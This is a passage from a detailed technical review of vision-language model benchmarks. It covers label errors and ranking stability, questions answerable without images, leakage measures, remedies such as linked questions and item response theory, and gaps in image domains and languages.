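EVA-02 scored 90.1% on the old labels because it had learned to reproduce many of their errors. The relabelers confirmed the old label for only 86% of the photographs, so a model that never named an absent object could score no more than about 86%. Under the new labels, EVA-02 lost 5.8 points that it had earned by reproducing errors and gained 5.7 elsewhere, while GPT-4o lost only 3.6 and gained 9.6.

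Some of these gains come from more generous scoring. The new rule accepts the name of any ImageNet object in the photograph and counts every answer as correct for the 4.3% of photographs that contain none. Models with low scores had more to gain from both changes, which probably explains part of PaliGemma 2's rise. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, which extends the relabeling to all 50,000 photographs, says that these scoring changes prevent direct comparison between the new accuracies and the old ones. It reports gains of 5 to 6% for vision-language models and at most 1.2% for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

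The correction cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7, but it changed the ranking much less than *RePOPE* did. The rank correlation between the old and new orders is 0.94, and the five vision-language models stayed in the last five places. The models that changed places had similar scores. EfficientNetV2-XL, which trained on a larger ImageNet collection, fell from third place to fifth, behind two versions of SigLIP 2 that had been at most two points below it.

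Models rank very differently on mislabeled photographs alone. On 1,894 photographs that each show one ImageNet object but carry the wrong label, vision-language models took the first four places and EVA-02 came twelfth. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reported the same contrast in 2021. Correcting ImageNet's labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 classifiers, but it moved the leader to 29th place on the mislabeled images alone.

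### Corrections that left the order almost intact

A high error rate does not necessarily change a ranking much. Almost a third of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard have no correct label, yet when Guo rescored 103 models using only the objects that relabelers had found, the top ten moved by two places at most. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.93, so about 19 in 20 pairs of models kept their order. However, Guo left out photographs with no ImageNet object. The 103 models also varied in quality, so they include many pairs whose order no correction could plausibly reverse.

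Under this scoring, the best model's accuracy rose only slightly, from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained marks on 26% of the items it had apparently failed and lost them on 13% of those it had apparently answered correctly. Total accuracy can therefore change little even when many items were wrongly marked.

The ranking also barely changed when Yuan and colleagues cleaned their pool of 18 benchmarks, but results for single benchmarks vary more. In *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) revised seven Japanese sets of image questions in two rounds of human review and tested ten models before and after.

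| Dataset | Average accuracy before (%) | Average accuracy after (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JGraphQA (charts and tables) | 82.5 | 85.7 | 1.00 |
| JA-Multi-Image-VQA (several images) | 66.5 | 71.1 | 0.99 |
| CVQA-JA (culture) | 62.6 | 65.3 | 0.96 |
| Heron-Bench (culture) | 46.9 | 62.2 | 0.95 |
| JA-VLM-Bench (culture) | 64.1 | 64.9 | 0.88 |
| CC-OCR-JA (reading text) | 22.4 | 65.8 | 0.78 |
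| JDocQA (documents) | 42.5 | 68.8 | 0.77 |

Sugiura and colleagues conclude that the revision preserved the rankings. That is fair for most of the sets but generous for CC-OCR-JA and JDocQA, where a correlation of 0.77 or 0.78 among ten models means that a typical model moved about two places. These two sets also changed most. The team replaced CC-OCR-JA's task of transcribing all the text in a picture with short questions and removed 26% of JDocQA's items, so the low correlations partly reflect a different test. In JGraphQA and CVQA-JA, more than half the items needed no change, and the order of the models hardly changed.

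The gap between the best and worst models grew on five of the seven sets, which also fits the formula's prediction. On JA-VLM-Bench it grew from 28.7 to 53.1 points, though that set has only 49 questions.

Scorer errors can have a similar effect to wrong labels. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a judge model reviewed answers that automatic graders had rejected. On ST-VQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the judge accepted 47.7% of the rejected answers from InternVL3, an open model. Counting such answers as correct raised scores on that set by 9.2 points on average. The ranking changed on only two datasets, and each time only two neighbouring models swapped places, but the comparison included just four models, which left little room for larger changes. On three datasets, the average correction was larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring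 models, so even where the ranking held, the narrowest gaps were weak evidence that one model was better.

Rankings were less stable on one benchmark outside vision. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines tests in which systems turn questions into database queries, and finds only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction. On nine questions, the correction changed CHESS's result from failure to success and SFT CodeS-15B's from success to failure. CodeS had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on worked examples, and may have picked up the annotators' mistakes from those examples, much as EVA-02 did from ImageNet.

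### When to expect a different order

Wrong labels can separate two models by at most the share of labels that are wrong, and the gap is that large only if one model matches every wrong label and the other matches none. The human audit of MMStar implies a defect rate of 7.4%, which is smaller than the 9.5-point range of the top ten models in the September 2025 standings. Unless the audit missed many defects, defects can't account for that whole range.

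The leaders' scores on MMBench were much closer, with about 0.2 points between neighbours and 2.1 points between first and tenth place. If 5.3% of the labels are defective, as the same audit implies for version 1.1, a model could gain a 0.2-point lead just by matching 4 percentage points more of the defective labels than its rival. In the ImageNet study, GPT-4o matched 8 points more of the rejected labels than Qwen3-VL did, so a difference of 4 points would be unremarkable. Reversing first and tenth place would take a difference of about 40 points, which is unlikely between models of the same kind.

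MME is more exposed to the problem that *RePOPE* uncovered, because all its answers are "yes" or "no". If an image's "yes" label is wrong, a model that sees the image correctly answers "no" to both of its questions and gets one mark, the same as a model that always says "yes". How much this distorts the ranking depends on whether the wrong labels lean towards one answer, as POPE's did, and there is no known count of wrong labels by answer for MME.

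## How many questions can be answered without the image?

Recent language models correctly answer about half of the questions in MMMU, a set of university exam questions, without seeing the images, and about two thirds of those in AI2D. They do much worse on MMStar, which its team filtered to prevent this, and a text-only model that had no part in the filtering did no better on it than random guessing. The share of a benchmark's questions that can be answered without the image is hard to measure, because it depends on which models are tested and how many of them must answer a question correctly for it to count.

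An item can have a correct gold label and still be answerable without its image. Suppose an annotator had written this question about the bus-stop photograph: "Which of these keeps off the rain? A. Handbag B. Umbrella C. Clock D. Timetable". The label B is right, but the question tests only vocabulary. If a benchmark has many such items, a developer who swaps in a better language model will see the score rise and may conclude that the model's vision has improved.

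### Why a blind answer can be right

There are four main reasons. The examples come from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* and *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The question gives the answer away | "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" |
| General knowledge is enough | "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?" |
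| The usual answer is a good guess | "What color is the toilet?" |
| The model saw the item in training | A question asks which letter marks the heart's pacemaker in a diagram, and the model remembers the letter |

A blind run, in which a model gets the question and options but no image, doesn't show which of these reasons produced the right answers. Huang and colleagues judged that 43.1% of the questions in ScienceQA did not need the image, but only 3.0% of those in MMMU. Yet GPT-4o scored 46.1% on their MMMU questions from the text alone, when random guessing would give 26.0%. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, it would have known about 27% of the answers. Since so few of the MMMU questions plainly didn't need the image, most of its success must have come from something else, such as ruling out unlikely options or remembering the question.

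### What did the blind runs of 2024 find?

MMStar's team tested 22 language models on the six benchmarks from which they later drew their questions. The results for Gemini Pro, then one of the strongest, were:

| Benchmark | Random choice (%) | Gemini Pro without images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 24.2 | 68.9 |
| AI2D | 23.8 | 59.2 |
| MMMU | 22.1 | 42.9 |
| SEED-Bench (images) | 24.3 | 35.5 |
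| MathVista | 17.9 | 23.3 |
| MMBench | 0.0 | 18.4 |

The team also counted how many of eight models answered each question correctly. At least six were correct on 57.2% of ScienceQA questions and 46.2% of AI2D questions. Luck can't explain these rates, since if eight models guessed independently among four options, at least six would be correct on only about 0.4% of questions.

However, the ScienceQA baseline may be too low. Huang and colleagues put random guessing at 35.5% on their selection of its questions, probably because some have only two options. Against that baseline, Gemini Pro's 68.9% would be somewhat less striking, though still far above chance.

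MMBench appears to depend much more on its images than MMMU does, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Random guessing scores near zero on MMBench because of circular evaluation, but 22.1% on MMMU. Correcting for guessing lowers Gemini Pro's MMMU score without images from 42.9% to about 27%. That is still higher than its 18.4% on MMBench, but the gap shrinks from 24 points to 8.

### Multi-modal gain and leakage

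To separate what a model sees from what it already knows, Lin Chen and colleagues defined two measures. Multi-modal gain is the number of points that the image adds to a model's score. Multi-modal leakage is the number of points by which the vision-language model, tested without images, beats the language model it was built from:

gain = *S*(with image) − *S*(without image)

leakage = max(0, *S*(without image) − *S*(original language model))

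The second formula is based on the idea that training on images and captions should not help a model answer questions without their images. If its score without images rises anyway, the training data may have included the test questions.

In an extreme case, the open model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU with the images and 43.6% without them. Mixtral-8x7B, the language model it is built on, scored 25.7%. The 44.8% would have looked respectable in early 2024, but the images accounted for only 1.2 points of it (the model's gain). Without the images, the model still beat Mixtral by 17.9 points (its leakage).

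The leakage figure is uncertain because language models often refuse to answer a question about a missing image or reply in a form that the scoring program cannot read. Mixtral scored 35.1% on MMMU when it was first shown two worked examples, which reduce both problems. Measured against that baseline, Sphinx-X-MoE's leakage falls from 17.9 points to 8.5.

Monkey-Chat's result on MMStar shows the same weakness more clearly. Without images it scored 24.8%, almost exactly what random choice would give. Qwen-7B, the language model it was built on, scored only 7.2%, so the formula still gives Monkey-Chat a leakage of 17.6 points. A positive leakage figure may mean only that training on images taught the model to pick an option every time.

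Gain is also hard to compare between benchmarks. Across the 16 models tested, it averaged 50.1 points on MMBench and 5.8 on MMMU. Lin Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' training data covered MMBench's subjects better, but circular evaluation must also have contributed to the difference by lowering MMBench's blind scores.

A small gain from the image can also mean that a task is too hard for the models even with it. When Joshi and colleagues removed the images, their models' scores fell by 60.2 points on counting but only 14.9 on spatial reasoning. The spatial scores had little room to fall, because even the best model at spatial reasoning scored only 36.8% on the cleaned questions with the images.

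### Newer models do better without the images

Blind scores have risen since 2024, although the questions are the same. Yuan and colleagues gave the text of each item to five models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and took eight answers from each. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. Both averages are higher than Gemini Pro's scores, even though most of the five models are small and cheap. The newer models may know more science, or they may have seen more of the test questions in training, but we can't distinguish these explanations from blind accuracy alone.

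They then removed every item on which average blind accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. This took out 9,465 of the 23,250 items in their pool, or 40.7%.

Joshi and colleagues removed even more, dropping 54% of 471,120 items after running 27 models on them without images. They dropped 72% of the items in their general category. They write that over 70% of VQA v2, which supplies 97% of that category, can be answered from language alone.

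That conclusion is too strong, because they dropped a VQA v2 question if even one of the 27 models got it right. Their own paper gives the formula for how often this happens by luck. If *M* models each guess among *N* equally likely answers, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*

If 27 models guess on a yes/no question, at least one is almost certain to be right. Joshi and colleagues justify the strict rule by saying that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-text answer, but many answers in VQA v2 are colours, small numbers, or yes or no. If each model independently had just a 5% chance of answering correctly, at least one of the 27 would succeed on 75% of the questions. A removal rate of 72% is therefore possible even if each model almost always fails without the image.

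The rule for MMBench dropped an item if more than six of the 27 models answered it correctly. If all 27 guessed at random among four options, an average of 6.75 would be right on each question, and more than six would be right on 53% of the questions. Such a rule can therefore remove about half of the sound items in a four-option benchmark.

Yuan and colleagues' rule is much less vulnerable to lucky guesses. It uses 40 answers per item, and if each were an independent guess among four options, fewer than one item in 5,000 would have more than 50% correct answers. The true rate is higher because a model's eight answers to the same question are not independent. But an item that most models repeatedly answer correctly without the image probably contains a usable clue.

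### Does MMStar really need its images?

In the original tests, 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on MMStar, compared with 24.6% for random choice. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team had already used eight of those models to filter out questions they tended to answer correctly. Refusals also lowered some scores, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 12.2%.

A later test avoids both problems. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured the probability that Qwen2-7B gave to the correct option on each MMStar question. Qwen2-7B is a language model that was not used to filter the benchmark's questions. The average was 24.2%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

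Degtiarev and colleagues ran their three small models on MMStar with and without the images. On 303 questions, or 20.2% of the benchmark, the same number of models answered correctly both times.

Many such ties would occur even if every question needed its image. If a single model were right on 60% of questions with the image and 30% without it, and the two results were independent, it would be right both times on 18% of questions and wrong both times on 28%. The image would therefore appear to make no difference on 46% of them.

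A permutation test estimates how many ties to expect by chance. Degtiarev and colleagues randomly reassigned the blind results to questions, so a question about a triangle might be paired with the blind answers to one about a dog. They kept the three models' results for each question together, which preserved each model's blind accuracy and the models' tendency to succeed on the same questions. They recounted the ties after each of 999 shuffles. The average share of ties was 17.0%, and no shuffle reached the observed 20.2%, so the *p*-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.001.

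The real excess is 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean that 48 questions can be answered without the image. On 164 of the 303 tied questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image. All three were right both times on only 26, which is 1.7% of MMStar. On the other 113, one or two models were right each time, though not necessarily the same ones.

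The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), while coarse perception had none. Degtiarev and colleagues note that this pattern would be consistent with models using knowledge in place of the image. Another explanation is that some questions are so hard, or so badly labelled, that models fail them under any conditions. Such questions also produce more ties than shuffled data would, even though models can't answer them without the image.

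The results also depend on which models are tested. Without the images, 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's replies contained no readable option, compared with 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. Leaving gpt-5-nano out raised the excess to 7.7 points. A group of stronger models that always attempted an answer could well reveal more blind-solvable items than these three did.

### Linked questions: MMEvalPro

Huang and colleagues made suspicious items harder to pass by luck instead of removing them. For each multiple-choice question they took from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista, annotators also wrote a perception question about what the image shows and a knowledge question about the facts or rule needed. Their benchmark, MMEvalPro, has 2,138 of these triplets. Its main measure, genuine accuracy, gives credit only if a model answers all three questions correctly.

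On the ScienceQA part, the rule had a dramatic effect on the models of 2024:

| | Original question (%) | All three questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without images | 67.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o with images | 84.1 | 49.7 |
| Graduate students | 76.9 | 64.4 |
| Random guessing | 35.5 | 2.4 |

Access to the image raised GPT-4o's score by 16.5 points on the original questions and by 39.4 points on MMEvalPro's triplets. MMEvalPro is therefore much better at distinguishing between models with and without access to the image.

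Huang and colleagues also conclude that a model which gets the original question right and a linked one wrong did not really understand the original. Their data give little support for this. With images, GPT-4o answered 77.5% of all the ScienceQA perception questions correctly, and 77.2% of those whose original question it had answered correctly, so getting the original right barely changed its chance of getting the perception question right. Its score fell from 84.1% on the original questions to 49.7% on whole triplets, but three unrelated questions of the same difficulty would produce about the same drop, to 49.0% (0.841 × 0.775 × 0.752).

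One of Huang and colleagues' examples only partly supports their view. In a triangle where angle A is 110°, the lines that bisect angles B and C meet at a point O, and the task is to find angle BOC. The text is enough to answer this, since the angle is 90° plus half of 110°, or 145°. GPT-4o answered correctly but got both linked questions wrong. On the knowledge question, about the general relation between angles BOC and A, it chose 180° minus half of angle A, although it had used the right formula on the original question. That inconsistency supports their view. On the perception question, it counted five triangles in the drawing instead of two. It would have lost the credit for this mistake even if it had chosen the right formula, although the number of triangles has no bearing on the angle. The perception question makes the triplet depend on the image, but the original question can still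 be answered without it.

### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind run finds only the clues that a model can already use. Brown and colleagues wanted to find the clues that a model could learn from a benchmark, such as one answer being right unusually often. They recommend that designers train a text-only model on their own test questions before releasing the benchmark.

The procedure is a form of cross-validation. The designer divides the questions into five groups, trains the model on the text and answers of four groups, and tests it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that was not trained on it. Any improvement over the untrained model must come from patterns that the questions share. On MMMU the procedure takes 14 minutes on one H200 processor.

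| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Change (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions built from templates, which leaves strong patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. CV-Bench has 64 questions about whether books or another object is closer, and the answer is the books in 60 of them.

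The multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench shows why the extra training step is worthwhile. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on it and 24.2 on MMStar, so in an ordinary blind test the two benchmarks' questions would have looked equally hard to answer without visual input. Training raised the score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

The method also helps separate the reasons for blind success. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, yet training on the test set hardly helped Qwen2-7B there. Brown and colleagues infer that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge models already have. That could include memorized test items, which this method can't detect. The size of the changes also depends on the measure. The table uses the average probability given to the right option, but training raised plain accuracy on MMMU by 5.4 points.

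Models can learn such patterns without seeing the test set. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model, on 10,000 new questions built from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the gain is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

They then used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to predict from answer statistics. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the rules also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. On MMMU, removing the 100 most learnable questions had no more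 effect than removing 100 at random.

### Estimating the image's role statistically

Another approach keeps the doubtful items and estimates how much each one depends on the image. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

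*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) splits both a model's ability and a question's difficulty into three parts, one for the image alone, one for the text alone and one for combining them. The mosquito question should be easy from the text alone. The question about the heart's pacemaker should depend on the combined part, because a model has to know what the pacemaker is and also find it in the diagram. A benchmark could then rank models by their ability to combine image and text, and give priority to the questions that measure it.

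Uebayashi and colleagues tested their method, M3IRT, with 24 vision-language models on three benchmarks. It kept the ranking of the models close to the original even when half of the questions were artificially generated low-quality ones. But artificial bad questions may be easier to recognise than real ones with subtle clues. Twenty-four models may also be too few. Joshi and colleagues avoided item response theory for their own benchmark because they argue that a stable fit usually needs results from hundreds of varied models. M3IRT also has more quantities to estimate because it splits ability and difficulty into parts.

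The three remedies suit different situations. Training on the test set takes few resources and works best before release, when a designer can still rewrite the questions, but it mainly catches patterns within the benchmark. Linked questions also guard against memorised answers, but people must write two new questions for every old one. M3IRT needs no new questions, but it requires results from many models.

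### Should a benchmark exclude prior knowledge?

People use prior knowledge whenever they look at something. A driver who sees part of a red octagonal sign behind a branch knows that it says "stop", and a model that can fill in the missing letters is more useful than one that can't. Items on which prior knowledge helps are therefore fair in a test of how useful a model is, but they become a problem when someone treats the score as a measure of vision.

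Strict filtering can distort a benchmark in the opposite direction. Without the image, a language model guesses that a toilet is white. If a designer removes every toilet question that the model gets right this way, only pink, blue or green toilets will remain. A model that relies on experience would fail nearly all of these questions, although it would be right about most real toilets. The filtered set is a good test of whether a model uses the image, but a poor estimate of how often it will be right in ordinary use.

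Publishing the blind score beside the normal one would serve both purposes without removing any questions. Suppose two models both score 80% on a benchmark, but one scores 70% without the images and the other 40%. The first is the riskier choice for unusual images, because far more of its right answers could have come from the text alone.

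## Which kinds of images, tasks and languages are missing?

None of the four benchmarks is designed to test models on satellite photographs, surveillance images, driving scenes or dense financial tables, and they contain few medical images. Each question comes with a single image, and only MMBench has a version in a second language. These gaps can change how models rank. In 2024, GPT-4o beat Cambrian-1-8B, a small open model, when their scores in five domains were averaged one way and lost to it when they were averaged another way.

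### Abilities and domains

An ability is a skill, such as counting or reading text. A domain is a kind of image and its use, such as satellite photographs or financial charts. The four benchmarks group their questions mainly by ability, so their categories give little information about the images.

A sample question in Liu and colleagues' MMBench paper asks how many tennis balls lie on a racket. A surveillance question in MME-RealWorld, a larger benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, requires a model to count 133 vehicles. A model that reliably counts the tennis balls could still be useless for counting vehicles in traffic.

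| Benchmark | Groups its questions by | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|
| MME | 14 subtasks | 77% show posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks or artworks; 10% are from COCO |
| MMBench | 20 abilities | 80.5% internet, 5.6% COCO, 4.8% ScienceQA, 9% other datasets |
| MM-Vet | 6 skills in 16 combinations | 187 images from the internet, 10 film scenes, 3 chest X-rays |
| MMStar | 6 skills, split into 18 narrower ones | Six older benchmarks |

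This list doesn't show which domains MMBench covers, because "Internet" identifies only an image's source, not its content. The printed examples suggest simple material. One chart question asks which fruit most children liked, a much simpler task than finding a figure in a company's accounts.

### MMStar inherited its images

MMStar's team balanced its questions by ability but took all of them from older benchmarks. Sharma, Saxon and Wang (2024), in *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks*, list how many came from each:

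| Source | Questions in MMStar | Share (%) | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 424 | 28.3 | Photographs |
| MMBench | 366 | 24.4 | Mostly pictures from the internet |
| MathVista | 345 | 23.0 | Geometry diagrams, charts and others |
| AI2D | 196 | 13.1 | Science diagrams |
| MMMU | 100 | 6.7 | University exam material |
| ScienceQA | 69 | 4.6 | School science |

About half of MMStar comes from two general benchmarks, and another quarter comes from science diagrams, school questions and university exams. The experts selected questions from an existing pool, so MMStar lacks any kind of image that the pool lacked.

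Some of MMStar's sources are themselves collections. MathVista's 6,141 questions come from 31 datasets, as Huang and colleagues note, so a question may have appeared in two benchmarks before MMStar. MathVista adds some variety because it includes a few medical images and abstract scenes, but MMStar's coverage still depends on choices made years earlier for other purposes.

### What is thin or absent?

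#### Small details in large scenes

MMBench and MMStar have small images, averaging 512 pixels in width. The average is 1161 by 840 in MME, 1200 by 675 in MM-Vet and about 2000 by 1500 in MME-RealWorld. A road sign filling a thousandth of the picture would measure about 12 by 12 pixels in an average MMBench image and 55 by 55 in MME-RealWorld. Nobody could read the smaller sign, so a benchmark with small images cannot include questions about it.

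Image detail affects scores even at the size of MMStar's images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reports that GPT-4V scored 46.1% at low resolution and 57.1% at high resolution. Its score on fine-grained perception, which includes counting and locating objects, rose from 32.8% to 51.4%.

#### Satellite, surveillance, driving and dense tables

MME-RealWorld gives the clearest measurement of how models handle these domains. Zhang and colleagues used it to test 29 models in 2024. The table gives four models' scores on the perception questions, which ask what is in the image and need little reasoning. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

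| Domain | Questions | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Cambrian-1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in everyday scenes | 5,740 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 58.7 |
| Diagrams and tables | 5,433 | 70.2 | 67.4 | 46.7 | 32.7 |
| Satellite and aerial | 3,738 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 28.9 | 40.1 |
| Driving | 3,660 | 34.6 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 38.5 |
| Surveillance | 2,196 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 47.7 |
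| Average, each question counted equally | 20,767 | 59.0 | 52.9 | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| Average, each domain counted equally | | 53.7 | 47.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 |

None of the 29 models scored above 45% on satellite images or 41% on driving. Models that read text in street scenes well evidently don't always do well on other tasks. Scores varied most on dense tables. Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o were less than four points apart on text in scenes but more than 23 apart on diagrams and tables.

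These scores do not isolate the effect of an unfamiliar domain. Some of the satellite images are very large, so a model may fail because the target is tiny rather than because aerial views are unfamiliar. Some models also lost marks through caution. The fifth answer option, that the object is not in the image, is correct for at most 5% of questions, but nearly all the models chose it far more often. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.7% on satellite images, much worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial models also scored lower because they sometimes refused to answer and because file-size limits meant some images had to be compressed.

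#### Medical images

*MMBU* (D'Cunha et al., 2026) compares medical benchmarks by how many image types they contain. The health and medicine part of MMMU has six, and MMBU has 35. MM-Vet has one type of medical image, the chest X-ray, with three questions. MMStar took only 100 questions from all of MMMU, and medicine is one of MMMU's six disciplines.

Even a benchmark with a separate medical score can cover few types of medical image. MMGist, the filtered collection that Yuan and colleagues released in 2026, bases its medical score on two sources, and one of them, SLAKE, has three image types.

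#### Several images at once

People often want a model to compare photographs or find one page among many. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took questions from MMStar and other sets and surrounded each image with up to 35 unrelated ones. The model had to answer the original question and ignore the unrelated images.

The test covered nine models that were current in mid-2024. On questions from SEED-Bench, MMBench, ScienceQA and AI2D, most models' accuracy fell steeply with the first few extra images and more slowly after that. The decline was similar whether the images came one after another or as tiles in a single picture, so the tiles' lower resolution cannot be the whole explanation.

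Part of the decline may come from ambiguous questions. Sharma and colleagues screened out image sets that shared the same objects, but some MMStar questions ask about an image's style or mood, and it may be unclear which of the nine images they refer to. The test measures whether a model can ignore irrelevant images, which is a different task from combining information from several. The image sequences in *MM-Vet v2* come closer to testing the latter.

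### The mix of images can decide the winner

A benchmark's overall score is a weighted average of its scores in each domain:

overall score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *s* is the score in a domain and *w* is that domain's share of the total weight. If every question counts equally, a domain's weight depends on how many questions the team happened to collect for it.

GPT-4o led Cambrian-1-8B by 19 points on text in scenes and 14 on diagrams and tables, but trailed by 11 on satellite images, 14 on surveillance and 16 on driving. Text and diagrams make up 54% of the perception questions, so GPT-4o won by 46.4 to 43.8 when every question counted equally. Weighting the domains equally reduces the share of those two domains to 40%, and GPT-4o then lost by 41.9 to 43.5. With more than 20,000 questions, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

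GPT-4o wins when its two strong domains, text and diagrams, together get more than about 45% of the weight, assuming they split that share equally and the other three domains split the rest equally. Neither average is correct for everybody, since a company that processes invoices should give driving no weight and one that analyses dashcam pictures should give it nearly all.

The models in this example are old, but skills are still uneven in 2026. These are MMGist scores for three recent models:

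| Skill | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and text | 82.3 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Spatial understanding | 79.7 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Visual perception | 75.4 | 58.5 | 63.2 |
| Expert knowledge | 70.2 | 60.9 | 54.5 |
| Science and mathematics | 61.2 | 46.1 | 48.3 |
| Medical | 58.0 | 46.6 | 35.2 |
| Visual logic | 40.4 | 25.8 | 30.3 |
| Average, each question counted equally | 68.0 | 52.9 | 50.8 |
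| Average, each skill counted equally | 66.8 | 51.4 | 52.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about twice as high on diagrams and text as on visual logic. Some of that difference is due to the choice of questions, because the visual logic group includes the extremely hard ZeroBench.

Comparing two models on the same questions gives better evidence of uneven skill. GPT-5 led Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, a small model from ByteDance, by 11.4 points on medical questions and trailed it by 8.4 on spatial ones. As in 2024, which of the two ranks higher depends on how the scores are averaged.

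### Languages and places

The questions in MME, MM-Vet and MMStar are in English. MME includes 20 images of Chinese text, but the task is to recognise the correct English translation. MMBench has a full Chinese version, translated from the English questions.

Zhang and colleagues find two faults in Chinese benchmarks made this way. First, the language of the question may not match the language in the image. If a translator put the bus-stop question into Chinese but left the English timetable in the photograph, the item would test whether a model can read English and answer in Chinese. That is a real skill, but a passenger in Chengdu needs a model that can read a Chinese timetable. Second, translation software does not always preserve a question's exact meaning.

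The criticism of translation quality applies less to MMBench, because people checked GPT-4's translations. But checking the wording does nothing about the images.

For their own Chinese benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reused images that contained no English text, including many satellite, driving and surveillance pictures, and four researchers translated the existing questions about them. For text in scenes, diagrams and tables, the team collected new images with Chinese content.

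MME-RealWorld reports that Qwen2-VL and InternVL-2 did better on its Chinese benchmark than on its English one, and attributes this to their developers optimising them for Chinese. The scores by domain give little support to that explanation. From English to Chinese, Qwen2-VL's average over all perception questions rose from 59.0% to 59.8%, but its average over the five domains fell from 53.7% to 52.8%. It gained 19 points on diagrams and tables and lost 11 on text in scenes. InternVL-2's average over all questions also rose while its average over the domains fell. The Chinese tables are also different documents from the English ones, and may simply be easier.

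#### Same questions or local questions?

In *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, Manea and Libovický (2025) reviewed 23 multilingual benchmarks and found that two thirds relied on translation. They describe a conflict between language neutrality and cultural awareness. A language-neutral model treats the same content alike in every language, so it recognises the Eiffel Tower whether the question is in Czech or English. A culturally aware model adapts to what people in different places know and expect. For example, a "family meal" may suggest turkey and pie to an American and miso soup to someone in Japan.

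A translated benchmark is suited to comparing a model's ability across languages. Every language has the same images and equivalent questions, so a lower score in Czech is good evidence that the model is worse at Czech. A benchmark with local images and locally written questions is suited to testing how well a model handles local content, but its scores are not directly comparable between languages. If a model gets 70% on Japanese festivals and 60% on Vietnamese street food, the Vietnamese questions may just be harder.

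Recent single-language benchmarks mostly focus on local content. Three of the Japanese collections in *JAMMEval* cover culture, and *VMMU* tests models only in Vietnamese. These benchmarks help a developer choose a model for one country, but they don't show which languages a model handles poorly.

The MME, MMBench, MM-Vet and MMStar papers do not count images by country, so the share showing life outside North America and Europe is unknown. The volunteers who collected MMBench worked with research groups in China and Singapore, and some of its pictures show Chinese places.

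### What do people ask models to do with images?

Another way to find gaps is to look at what people use the models for. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which someone uploaded an image to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. To protect privacy, the study used short summaries of the conversations and images, which a language model, gpt-4o-mini, sorted into ten capabilities.

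| Capability | Share of labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects and scenes | 32.9 |
| Applying knowledge | 19.7 |
| Reading text | 19.4 |
| Writing text | 8.4 |
| Reasoning | 7.2 |
| Analysing data | 4.1 |
| Writing or fixing code | 3.6 |
| Processing documents | 1.8 |
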